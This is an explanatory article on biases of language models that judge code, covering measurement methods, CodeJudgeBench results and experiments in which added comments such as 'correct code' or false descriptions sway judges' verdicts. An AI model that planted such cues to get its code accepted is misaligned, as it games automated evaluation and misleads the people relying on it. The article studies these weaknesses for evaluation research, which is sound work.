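# Biases of language models that judge code, and how they differ from biases in judging prose

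## What a code judge does, and what sets code apart from prose

A code judge is a language model that assesses programs. In the general practice, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), a model reads a piece of work, often another model's output, and returns a verdict, a score or a preference. The method became popular for grading chatbot answers, and software engineers soon adopted it. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, counted 42 studies of model judges in software engineering up to August 2025, with 1 from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025. In 27 of the 42, the judge assessed generated code.

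A judge has a bias when a feature irrelevant to the question consistently pushes its verdicts in the same direction. This differs from the scattered mistakes that any judge makes.

### Why people ask a model

The usual way to learn whether a program works is to run it on some inputs and compare the outputs with the right ones. But somebody has to write those tests and set up a machine to run the program. Tests are hard to write for some work, such as training an AI model or collecting data from websites, as He and colleagues note. Existing tests often check too few cases. HumanEval, a popular set of 164 programming problems, has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) enlarged its tests about eightyfold and applied them to programs by 26 models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The largest drop in pass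 rates ranged from 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts per problem were counted.

One of the programs that had slipped through makes a good running example. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted, each element once. ChatGPT's answer, slightly condensed, was this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
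```

A Python set has no duplicates and no guaranteed order. The second line finds the shared elements and sorts them. The third line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, which discards the order. On HumanEval's inputs the numbers happen to come out in ascending order, so the function passed. Given two copies of the list 6, 8, 1, the function returns 8, 1, 6 in the standard Python interpreter.

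A careful human reviewer would probably catch this, but careful review is slow and expensive. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 84% of software-engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of the time, cost and specialist knowledge it requires. Automatic scores such as CodeBLEU, which compare a program's text with a reference solution, are easy to compute once somebody has written the reference.

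A code judge can also pick the best of several solutions, since a model can write ten almost as easily as one. An experiment described by He and colleagues used FLAMe, a judge that its developers trained from the model PaLM-2-24B on more than five million human judgments. FLAMe ranked ten programs for each HumanEval problem, all written by the older code model CodeGen-16B. Keeping only the top-ranked program raised the share of solved problems from 21.2% to 31.1%.

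Coding agents, in which a language model plans, edits files and calls tools in a loop, have the same need. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes judges that rank an agent's candidate patches (proposed changes to existing code) before anything runs, and decide whether to accept a patch or call in a person. Bias in these decisions affects which code ends up in the product.

### Correct, or good

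A survey by He and colleagues sorts the literature's criteria for judging code into functionality and quality. Functionality covers whether the program gives the expected output and copes with odd or invalid inputs. Quality covers readability, consistent style, efficiency and general helpfulness. The two can overlap. The survey counts efficiency as quality, but a programming contest with a time limit treats a slow program as a wrong one.

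The function above is objectively incorrect, but its quality is partly a matter of judgment. It is short and its names are sensible, but it does one pointless conversion, so two experienced developers could reasonably give it different marks. A feature can also affect quality without affecting correctness. Renaming `shared` to `q7`, for example, would make the function harder to read, so a judge should lower its score for readability but not for correctness.

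### Three terms for how judges work

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one candidate by itself. It gets the task description and the function `common`, and it answers yes or no, or gives a score, say from one to five. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates together and picks the better one. The rival here might be the same function with `return shared` as its last line, which is correct. (With more than two candidates to rank, the survey speaks of listwise judging.)

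Pairwise comparison and single scores both have drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the study that popularized using language models as judges, note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten programs already make 45 pairs. Single scores scale better, but they can miss a small difference between two candidates, and they may shift when the judge model changes. *FairJudge*, a paper on training a less biased judge, lists contradictions between pointwise and pairwise verdicts among the main defects of existing systems.

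An execution-free judge assesses a program from its text alone, without running it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) restrict *CodeJudgeBench*, their benchmark for code judges, to this case because running large numbers of candidate solutions takes computing power and a good deal of upkeep. To reject `common`, an execution-free judge has to work out from three lines of code that the last conversion loses the order, whereas a judge with a Python interpreter and the right test input could see the loss in the output.

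### The known biases of prose judges

Most of what researchers know about biased judges comes from prose: chatbot answers, summaries, explanations. Four biases matter most for the comparison with code.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the order. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed a judge the two similar answers, and then swapped their order. As judges, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first.

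Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer. The same team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time.

Authority bias is undue trust in anything that looks like expert backing. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) added an invented citation to one of two answers and checked whether the judge's choice stayed the same. ChatGPT kept its choice in 66.2% of cases, compared with 90.6% when the team repeated the question unchanged. The second figure is the baseline, because judges sometimes change their choices even when the input stays the same. GPT-4-Turbo kept its choice 84.6% of the time with the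 fake citation and 85.6% without it, so the citation had little effect on that model.

Self-preference is a judge's preference for its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 compare their own news summaries with those of the other models and of people. If two models judged only quality and agreed about it, the scores they gave their own summaries in the same comparison would add up to one, but the sums were above one. Models that the team trained to recognise their own texts better also preferred those texts more strongly.

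These models are now old, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026), an independent researcher working alone, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik calls position bias negligible in all five, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which is an easy test. Zheng and colleagues reported that their 2023 judges also declared a tie on identical answers, and showed position bias only when the answers were similar but not the same.

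Soumik's judges differ in how they respond to length. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, on pairs where the longer answer only adds padding. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. These numbers contradict a summary claim elsewhere in the paper that all the models prefer the shorter answer. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found position, length and self-preference effects in recent models that judge answers about images. The old biases therefore persist, though their size and sometimes their direction depend on the model.

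### What is different about code

Zhao and colleagues caution against assuming that such findings apply to code, for three reasons: programs can be executed, a tiny edit can change whether a program is correct while correct solutions vary widely in wording, and the available checks are often incomplete.

The most basic difference is that programs run. Monperrus (2026) points out in *Knowledge as Code* that a claim in prose has to be checked outside the text, by an experiment, a proof or a reading, whereas code can be checked with more code. A test calls the function and compares the result with an expected value, and anyone can repeat it later. As the sorting example shows, tests have limits. They cover only a handful of the enormous number of possible inputs, and Liu and colleagues note that no general tool exists for proving arbitrary programs correct. Still, one failing input shows that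 a program is wrong, and there is no comparable test for an essay.

Correctness is also brittle. Here is a right answer to the same task:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
```

Change the single character `&` to `|` and the function returns every element that occurs in either list. Software engineers produce such near-misses on purpose, for instance by swapping "<" for "≤", to find out whether a test suite notices. One word can reverse a sentence too, of course. But an essay with one false sentence is still mostly the same essay, and a teacher takes off a mark or two. And now another right answer:

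```python
def common(l1, l2):
    result = []
    for x in sorted(l1):
        if x in l2 and x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

The two correct functions share only their first line. Resemblance is therefore a poor guide for a judge of code, because changing one character can make a correct program wrong, and programs that look unrelated can both be correct.

The last difference is that a program, as Monperrus writes, has two readers, a person who recovers its meaning and a machine that executes it, while prose has only the human reader. The idea is older than language-model judges. *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments* (2018) describes software as a combination of an algorithmic channel for devices and a channel of comments and names for developers, and *NatGen* (2022) similarly distinguishes a formal channel from a natural one. The Python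 interpreter discards comments, and naming a variable `shared` or `q7` makes no difference to the result. An execution-free judge receives both channels in one stream of text, so it has to answer a question about the formal channel while also reading comments and names that sound informative.

### Why a bias can be provable in code and only arguable in prose

Part of a program's text has no effect on what the program does, so an experimenter can change that part knowing that the correct verdict stays the same. A surface cue is a feature of the text that does not affect what the program does, such as a comment, a variable name or a function that is never called. A behaviour-preserving change is an edit that leaves the program's output the same for every input.

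A program *P* is correct if, for every permitted input *x*, the task allows the output *P*(*x*). Let *P′* be the same program with an unused function added. Then *P′*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every *x*, so *P* and *P′* are either both correct or both wrong. If a judge calls *P* wrong and *P′* correct, one of the verdicts must be a mistake. The argument doesn't depend on knowing which one, so it works even where the tests are poor or missing. If the judge's mistakes favor one version across many programs, by more than its normal variation would explain, the judge has a bias.

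Doing the same with an essay is harder. Soumik's padded answers were meant to add nothing new, but a reader could argue that the longer version explained things better, and would sometimes be right. The same study found a large preference for answers with headings and bullet points over plain text with identical content. To argue that this was bias rather than a sensible preference for readable answers, Soumik had to compare the judges with people. Two annotators looked at 30 pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. This is decent evidence of bias, but it relies on the preferences of only two people.

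Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when they studied self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more. They declined to call this a bias because the samples were small and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. With code, one can at least attempt the rewrite and then test whether the program still behaves the same way.

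Position bias is the exception. It is as provable in prose as in code, because swapping the order of two candidates changes neither of them.

The argument for code depends on the edit being as harmless as it looks. A new function can replace an existing one with the same name. Renaming a parameter in Python breaks any call that passes it by name. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested judges with comments, new variable names and uncalled functions, and took care to avoid such name clashes.

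A judge that cannot fully work out what a program does might reasonably treat a confident comment or tidy naming as a hint that the program is correct, since careful authors may well make fewer errors. Relying on such cues could help outside the laboratory, but it fails in these experiments because the experimenter adds the same cue to both correct and incorrect programs, so the cue doesn't indicate which ones are correct.

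The proof covers only correctness. Somebody will have to read and maintain an unused function, so a judge of quality should mark it down. How much depends on what developers prefer, so judging the quality of code is much like judging an essay.

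## How bias in a code judge is measured

Researchers measure bias in a code judge by comparing its verdicts with known answers (accuracy experiments) and by editing a program's text to see whether the verdict changes (edit experiments).

### Accuracy experiments and edit experiments

An accuracy experiment needs programs whose correct verdict is already known. The verdict that the experimenter treats as true is the gold label, and for code it usually records whether the program passed a test suite. The judge can then err in two directions. A false acceptance is calling an incorrect program correct, and a false rejection is calling a correct program incorrect. (Some papers call these false positives and false negatives.)

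In an edit experiment, the judge assesses a program before and after a change that preserves its behaviour, such as an added comment. Moon and colleagues ran this experiment on programs already labelled correct or incorrect. They took 200 problems from a beginners' contest for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human submission per problem, which gave 2,000 programs. They removed the existing comments, applied six kinds of edit and reported the effect on correct and incorrect programs separately. They call a bias positive if the edit makes the judge more likely to call a program correct, whether or not it is, and negative if it makes the judge less likely to do so.

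A net change in verdicts can hide flips in both directions. If a judge accepts ten more programs after an edit, ten verdicts may have flipped, or 25 may have flipped to acceptance and 15 to rejection. Some of the flips are noise, which the experimenter has to subtract. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software for checking judges that includes a test with duplicate inputs for this purpose. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a similar check for pairwise judges, which counts how often a judge prefers one of two identical inputs.

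A judge that calls every program correct would pass any edit experiment perfectly, so an unchanging verdict doesn't show that a judge is good. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that steadiness under irrelevant changes and responsiveness to relevant ones are independent, so no single score can measure both. In the paper's comparison of seven judges of prose, at settings where they were steady, the judges scored 0.945 for steadiness and only 0.319 for responsiveness. Responsiveness is fairly easy to test with code, by changing `&` to `|` in a correct program and checking whether the verdict changes.

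### How accuracy can hide a bias

A hypothetical judge assesses 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs. It accepts 80 of the correct ones and 40 of the incorrect ones, so it is right about 80 correct and 60 incorrect programs, or 70% of the total.

Now the experimenter adds an irrelevant comment to all 200 programs. The judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and 50 of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is still 70%, because it is right about 140 programs: the 90 correct ones it accepts and the 50 incorrect ones it rejects. But the judge is more lenient, and anyone who merges whatever it accepts now merges 50 broken programs instead of 40.

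Accuracy stayed level only because half the programs in the set were correct. If 90% had been correct, the comment's effect on acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from 78% to 86%. If only 10% had been correct, the same effect would have lowered accuracy from 62% to 54%.

Two other measures avoid this problem. They come from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how well people pick out faint signals. Let *H* be the share of correct programs that the judge accepts and *F* the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. Then

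- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))/2

The function *z* turns a share into the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies below 0, so *z*(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below 1 and about 16% lies below −1, so *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

In the underlying model, each program has some level of apparent correctness to the judge. Correct programs have a higher level on average, but the levels for correct and incorrect programs form overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge says "correct" when the level exceeds a cut-off. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When *d′* is zero, the judge can't tell correct programs from incorrect ones. The threshold, *c*, is the position of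 the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. The judge is lenient if *c* is negative and strict if it is positive.

For the original programs, *z*(0.80) = 0.84 and *z*(0.40) = −0.25. So *d′* = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and *c* = −(0.84 − 0.25)/2, which is −0.29 using unrounded inputs. The table also shows the results with the comment added and for a second invented edit, which confuses the judge.

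| Programs | *H* | *F* | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| With an irrelevant comment | 90% | 50% | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| With a confusing edit | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.52 | −0.26 |

The comment moved *c* by 0.35 in the lenient direction. This is a threshold shift, meaning the judge labels both correct and incorrect programs "correct" more readily. The confusing edit barely moved *c* but halved *d′*. Moon and colleagues summarise their results for groups of programs by averaging the absolute changes in accuracy. On that measure both edits would score 10 points, since each moves both acceptance rates by 10.

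*d′* rose slightly with the comment because the bell curve is thin at its ends, so the rise in *H* from 80% to 90% is a larger step on the *z* scale than the rise in *F* from 40% to 50%. With 100 programs of each kind, though, the increase of 0.19 in *d′* is well within chance. A pure threshold shift that brought *H* to 90% would have raised *F* to about 57% and lowered accuracy to 66%. The measures can't be computed directly when *H* or *F* is 0% or 100%, because *z*(0) and *z*(1) are infinite. If a judge accepts no incorrect programs, for example, analysts usually add half a program to the accepted and rejected counts first.

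Real judges show the same pattern. Dev and colleagues edited transcripts of AI agents at work so that 16 followed a set of rules and 16 broke them. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 15 of the compliant transcripts and 11 of the noncompliant ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 12 of the compliant and 14 of the noncompliant. Both judges scored 26 out of 32, but *c* is −0.52 for Claude and +0.24 for Gemini. With only 16 transcripts of each kind, this is more an illustration than a finding about the two models.

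Larger comparisons from 2026 agree, though they don't concern code either. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 judge designs and found that their accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But on items that the paper labels "near-agreement", the rate of lenient verdicts ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate computers, found a large group of judges that accepted almost everything, including failures, and a smaller, strict group that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku.

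A threshold shift also distorts any score computed from the judge's verdicts. Suppose 60% of a coding model's programs are correct. The invented judge accepts 80% of those and 40% of the rest, or 64% overall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's two rates to correct such scores. In this example, the correction gives (64 − 40)/(80 − 40), which is the true 60%. But if the coding model starts adding the irrelevant comment, the judge accepts 74%, and the same correction gives (74 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 85%. The correction works only if the rates were estimated on programs with the same surface cues as the ones being scored.

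### CodeJudgeBench, step by step

The largest accuracy experiments on models that judge code without running it use CodeJudgeBench. Jiang and colleagues built it from 1,055 competition problems, published between May 2023 and April 2025, from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark for code-writing models. It contains 5,352 pairs of one good and one bad candidate, covering three tasks.

For code generation (2,103 pairs), models wrote several programs for each problem. Jiang and colleagues ran LiveCodeBench's tests on the programs and labelled a program good if it passed all of them and bad if it failed any. They dropped problems where the programs all passed or all failed, then drew one good and one bad program at random for each remaining problem. The judge has to pick the good program.

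The 2,409 code repair pairs come from giving a model failed programs with their error messages and collecting its attempted fixes. The same tests sorted the fixes into good and bad. The judge sees the problem, the broken program, the error message and two fixes.

For test generation (840 pairs), a model received a problem and an input and had to predict the correct output. The resulting test is valid only if the prediction is correct. The judge sees two tests with different inputs and has to pick the valid one.

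Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidates for all three tasks, and four more models contributed programs. Jiang and colleagues chose strong models because such models tend to make subtle errors. They instructed general-purpose judges to work out their own answer before choosing, with no ties allowed. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average across the two orders. A judge that always picks the first candidate therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing.

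Of the 26 judges, the nine that did not reason at length before giving a verdict all averaged below 60% accuracy across the three tasks. They included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 59.1%, and four models of 14 to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges. The 17 reasoning models ranged from 62.6% to 82.1%, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude 4 Sonnet second at 79.9%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, reached 65.6%, beating the specialised 70-billion-parameter judges. Accuracy also shifted when Jiang and colleagues removed comments, swapped the order of the candidates or changed which model had written the candidates.

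Pairwise accuracy measures discrimination, not leniency. If a comment makes both candidates look better by the same amount, the judge's choice doesn't change. Under the bell-curve model, a pairwise judge should be right with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z* and converts a position back into a share. The invented judge with *d′* = 1.09 would pick the correct program in about 78% of pairs, but readers couldn't tell from that figure that it accepts 40% of incorrect programs.

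People nevertheless use CodeJudgeBench scores to justify using a model for kinds of judging that the benchmark doesn't test. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code-writing models, chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge partly because the model scored 74.66% on CodeJudgeBench. That score measures how often the model picks the correct one of two candidates, but DevBench had it rate single completions for relevance and helpfulness. DevBench's own check supports the choice much better, since the judge's scores for 450 completions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average scores of three people.

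Two earlier benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest. *JudgeBench* contains pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labeled by objective correctness. Its coding part is small, and Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly perfect on it. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses pointwise judging, with the judge deciding whether a program is correct or fails in a particular way, such as giving a wrong answer or exceeding the time limit.

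CodeJudgeBench's results are becoming dated too. The version that Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026 still covers 26 judges, and adds edits to variable names and misleading comments. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more recently whether models can find errors in single programs, using submissions to a contest site that its users had already shown to be wrong. With one attempt per program, even the strongest models failed to identify the error in more than half of them. Using far more computation per program raised the success rate above 90%. Identifying an error is harder than answering "incorrect", so the one-attempt failure rate doesn't estimate how often models would accept a wrong program.

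### Ties in pointwise scores

Jiang and colleagues also had ten reasoning models score each code-generation candidate separately, from one to five, and then compared the scores within each pair. About half the pairs tied. The share of ties ranged from 37% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B to 60% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

QwQ-32B, for example, scored the good program higher in 46% of pairs, the bad one higher in 7%, and tied them in 47%. Breaking the ties by coin toss would make it right 69% of the time, compared with about three-quarters when it compared the two programs directly. Ties therefore account for much of its failure to score the good program higher, and it was usually right when its scores differed. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by contrast, scored the bad program higher more often than the good one, 31% to 21%, even though it picked the good program in about two-thirds of direct comparisons.

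When a judge gives a good program and a bad one the same score, it has in effect accepted the bad program if both get a five, or rejected the good one if both get a one. The published shares of ties don't separate these cases, so they can't show whether a judge is lenient or strict.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging suits code better, partly because code is either correct or not. This is sound advice for choosing among several candidates. But someone deciding whether to accept a single patch has no second candidate to compare it with, and a pointwise judge can also answer a yes-or-no question.

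Ties can also make accuracy figures misleading. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) applied MARCH, a published checking method, to code. One agent forms an opinion about a solution, another turns the opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims. With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, 78% to 95% of comparisons ended in a tie, because the questions generated for the two solutions were usually the same. On CodeJudgeBench, the method picked the correct solution only 20.7% of the time, while the same models scored 73.4% when prompted directly. The method's score is so far below 50% mostly because ties count as failures, rather than because it favors wrong programs.

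### Why judges score below chance on the "hard" pairs

CodeJudgeBench divides its pairs into easy, medium and hard. The scores on the hard ones look alarming, since many judges do worse than a coin. Here are the results for code generation, in percent:

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6 | 88.5 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1 | 89.7 | 49.3 |
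| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95.2 | 76.9 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 61.8 | 43.9 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 59.5 | 52.1 | 50.7 |

These low scores are partly an effect of selection. Jiang and colleagues classed a pair as hard when few of the top-performing judges got it right. If ten judges guessed at random and we kept only the pairs that three or fewer got right, those ten would average at most 30% on the remaining pairs, even though none of them was biased. An eleventh judge guessing at random would score about 50% on the same pairs.

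The last row of the table fits this account. AceCodeRM-7B is a weak judge that does little better than guessing on the easy pairs, yet on the hard ones it does better than QwQ-32B and far better than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Its mistakes probably have little in common with those of the stronger judges that were used to define the hard category.

When Aly and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on CodeJudgeBench in 2026, the two models scored 94.3% on easy pairs, 75.0% on medium ones and 45.1% on hard ones. Bad luck in the original run is unlikely to fully explain the low score on hard pairs, because judges that were only guessing would score about 50% when run again. The result suggests that related models repeat the same mistakes, perhaps because some bad programs look more convincing than the correct ones they are paired with. The other possibility is that some gold labels are wrong. Good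 judges would keep disagreeing with a wrong label, so the pair would tend to end up in the hard category. The overall averages don't have the selection problem, because they include every pair.

### How far to trust the gold labels

Labels from tests are more reliable for programs that fail than for programs that pass. For example, the faulty function `common` passed HumanEval's tests, so a judge's correct rejection of it would have counted as a false rejection.

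CodeJudgeBench takes its labels from LiveCodeBench, whose tests pass some wrong solutions. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own private tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. On 101 problems from another contest site, LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.9% of known wrong solutions, compared with 93.4% for a suite that Ma and colleagues built from human solutions and mistakes.

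Adding more tests of the same sort helps less and less. *OJBench* (2025) found that the scores of all the models it tested, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell as it used more of its test cases. But Ma and colleagues show that additional random tests can find only so many bugs, because they tend to catch the same ones. If *p* is the average chance that one test exposes a bug and *ρ* is the correlation between tests, the share of bugs found levels off at about 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*). With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.1, for example, even a million tests find only about 89% of the bugs, the same share as ten independent tests.

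The missed bugs often involve rare inputs. In *Code2Bench* (2025), an average of 6.9% of submissions for one group of Python tasks passed at least 98% of a large test suite but failed the rest. Many of them would probably have passed a smaller suite. Better tests are possible, and *AetherCode* (2025) checks its suites much as one would check a judge, by measuring how many known correct solutions they accept and how many known incorrect ones they reject. Its suites classify all the collected solutions correctly, but they could still miss errors that none of those solutions contain.

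Estimates from 2026 are lower than LeetCode's but vary with the material. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that 1.85% of the patches that pass its tests are wrong. Its developers inserted the original bugs themselves and kept only those that the tests could detect, which probably helps keep the figure low. Xu and colleagues found that the best models, given plenty of computation, could uncover errors that the gold labels had missed in more than 5% of full-score submissions across roughly 30 contest problems.

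Wrong labels limit the accuracy that even a perfect judge can reach. Suppose 20% of the "good" programs in a set of pairs are wrong. Both programs in those pairs are then wrong, and a perfect judge that chooses between them at random scores 90% overall. If 40% are wrong, it scores 80%, which is less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.1%. LeetCode's error rates may not apply to CodeJudgeBench's pairs, and a program that passes every test is probably closer to correct than one that fails, so a capable judge could still favour it. The real limit is unknown, but tests that passed wrong programs may account for some of the roughly 18 points Gemini missed.

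Label errors affect edit experiments less, because these experiments use labels only to split the flips into correct and incorrect programs, and moderate errors have little effect there. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 100 "correct" programs are actually incorrect, and that the judge accepts them at the same rate as other incorrect programs. The measured *H* is then 76% instead of 80% before the comment is added, and 86% instead of 90% afterward. Discrimination on the original programs is measured as 0.96 instead of 1.09, but the measured threshold shift is 0.31, close to the true 0.35.

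## Comments that praise, disparage or misdescribe the code

Comments are the simplest surface cue to study because they don't affect how a program runs. Moon and colleagues added four kinds of comment to programs and checked whether the judges' verdicts changed.

### The programs, the judges and the comments

The 2,000 human-written programs, in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, come from CodeNet, a public collection of contest submissions. Half of the programs are correct. Moon and colleagues used only beginners' problems to keep the difficulty roughly even. For the incorrect half, they chose only programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, so that a judge couldn't reject one for an obvious syntax error. They removed the original comments, so the baseline programs have none.

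Six judges assessed the programs in all five languages: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The published version of the study adds two older code models, CodeLlama 34B and 7B, on Python only. Each judge read the task description and one program, wrote a short explanation and answered "correct" or "incorrect". None of the eight is one of the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

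The four comment cues were these:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim of correctness | "correct code" |
| Claim of expertise | "A recognized authority wrote this, guaranteeing the correctness of the approach." |
| Admission of inexperience | "A beginner wrote this snippet, and it may be prone to significant errors." |
| False description | "Make an empty tuple", in a program that computes a greatest common divisor |

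The first cue always used the same two words. Moon and colleagues wrote ten comments for the expertise cue and ten for the inexperience cue, then picked one at random for each program. For the false descriptions, they had o4-mini add two or three comments that were wrong about the code but reused terms from the problem. Three of the researchers then checked that the code still worked as before.

All ten expertise comments also include a promise that the code works, and all ten inexperience comments include a warning that it may not. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the author's status from the effect of the promise or warning. In one example of the false descriptions that Moon and colleagues print, the comments added to a correct program misdescribe it and also label it as wrong, with the words "erroneously", "which is false" and "Incorrectly assumes". Moon and colleagues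 don't report how many of the generated comments were like this.

### Sizes and directions

The claim of correctness made every judge more lenient in every language. GPT-4o accepted 5 to 8 percentage points more of the correct programs and rejected 9 to 12 points fewer of the incorrect ones. The changes were larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 13 to 19 points on each kind of program, and larger still for the two Llama models, at 20 to 35 points. Adding the two words raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%, and lowered the share of incorrect ones it rejected from 83.5% to 58.1%.

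False descriptions had the opposite effect. All six judges accepted fewer correct programs in all five languages, and they rejected more incorrect ones in every case except Gemini 2.0 Flash on Java, where the rate hardly changed. The average change was 15.3 points. GPT-4o's largest drop was 26.7 points, on correct Java programs. The paper's introduction reports this figure as a fall in accuracy, but it covers only correct programs. GPT-4o's accuracy on incorrect Java programs rose by 15.2 points, so its accuracy on the whole Java set fell by about 6 points.

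The admission of inexperience made the judges stricter in 95% of cases, by 5.6 points on average. GPT-4o-mini was among the most affected, and its acceptance rate for correct programs fell by 13 to 16 points. The claim of expertise had little effect, moving none of the six judges by more than 5.6 points in either column, and the direction varied. This effect is weaker than that of invented citations on ChatGPT when it judged prose, but closer to their small effect on GPT-4-Turbo.

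It's odd that a comment citing an expert's guarantee of correctness had so little effect when the bare words "correct code" had so much. The judging prompt asks for a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", so the short comment may look like a verdict somebody has already given. Or the longer comments may sound like boasting. Moon and colleagues didn't vary the wording of the short comment, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

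For comparison, new variable names moved the same judges by 4.3 points on average, and an unused function by 3.1.

### The comments mainly moved the threshold

Discrimination *d′* and the threshold *c* show whether a comment made a judge worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, or only more lenient or strict. Moon and colleagues report neither, so the last three columns below are calculated from their percentages for GPT-4o on Python. The false acceptance rate *F* is 100% minus the share of incorrect programs that the judge rejected.

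| Added comment | Correct accepted | Incorrect rejected | Accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% | 1.36 | −0.34 |
| Claim of correctness | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 1.44 | −0.70 |
| Claim of expertise | 84.6% | 60.8% | 72.7% | 1.29 | −0.37 |
| Admission of inexperience | 79.6% | 71.0% | 75.3% | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| False description | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 1.20 | +0.33 |

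For the false description, for example, *z*(0.605) is 0.27 and *z*(0.175) is −0.93. Their difference gives *d′* = 1.20, and minus half their sum gives *c* = +0.33.

GPT-4o was almost equally accurate with the claim of correctness (71.6%) and the false description (71.5%), but it accepted 49% of the incorrect programs with the claim and only 17.5% with the description. The distance between the two thresholds is 1.03 standard deviations, nearly as large as the distance between correct and incorrect programs. The changes in *d′* are much smaller. With 200 programs of each kind, the standard error is about 0.14 for each *d′* and 0.07 for each *c*, so chance could explain the Python changes in *d′* but not the large changes in *c*.

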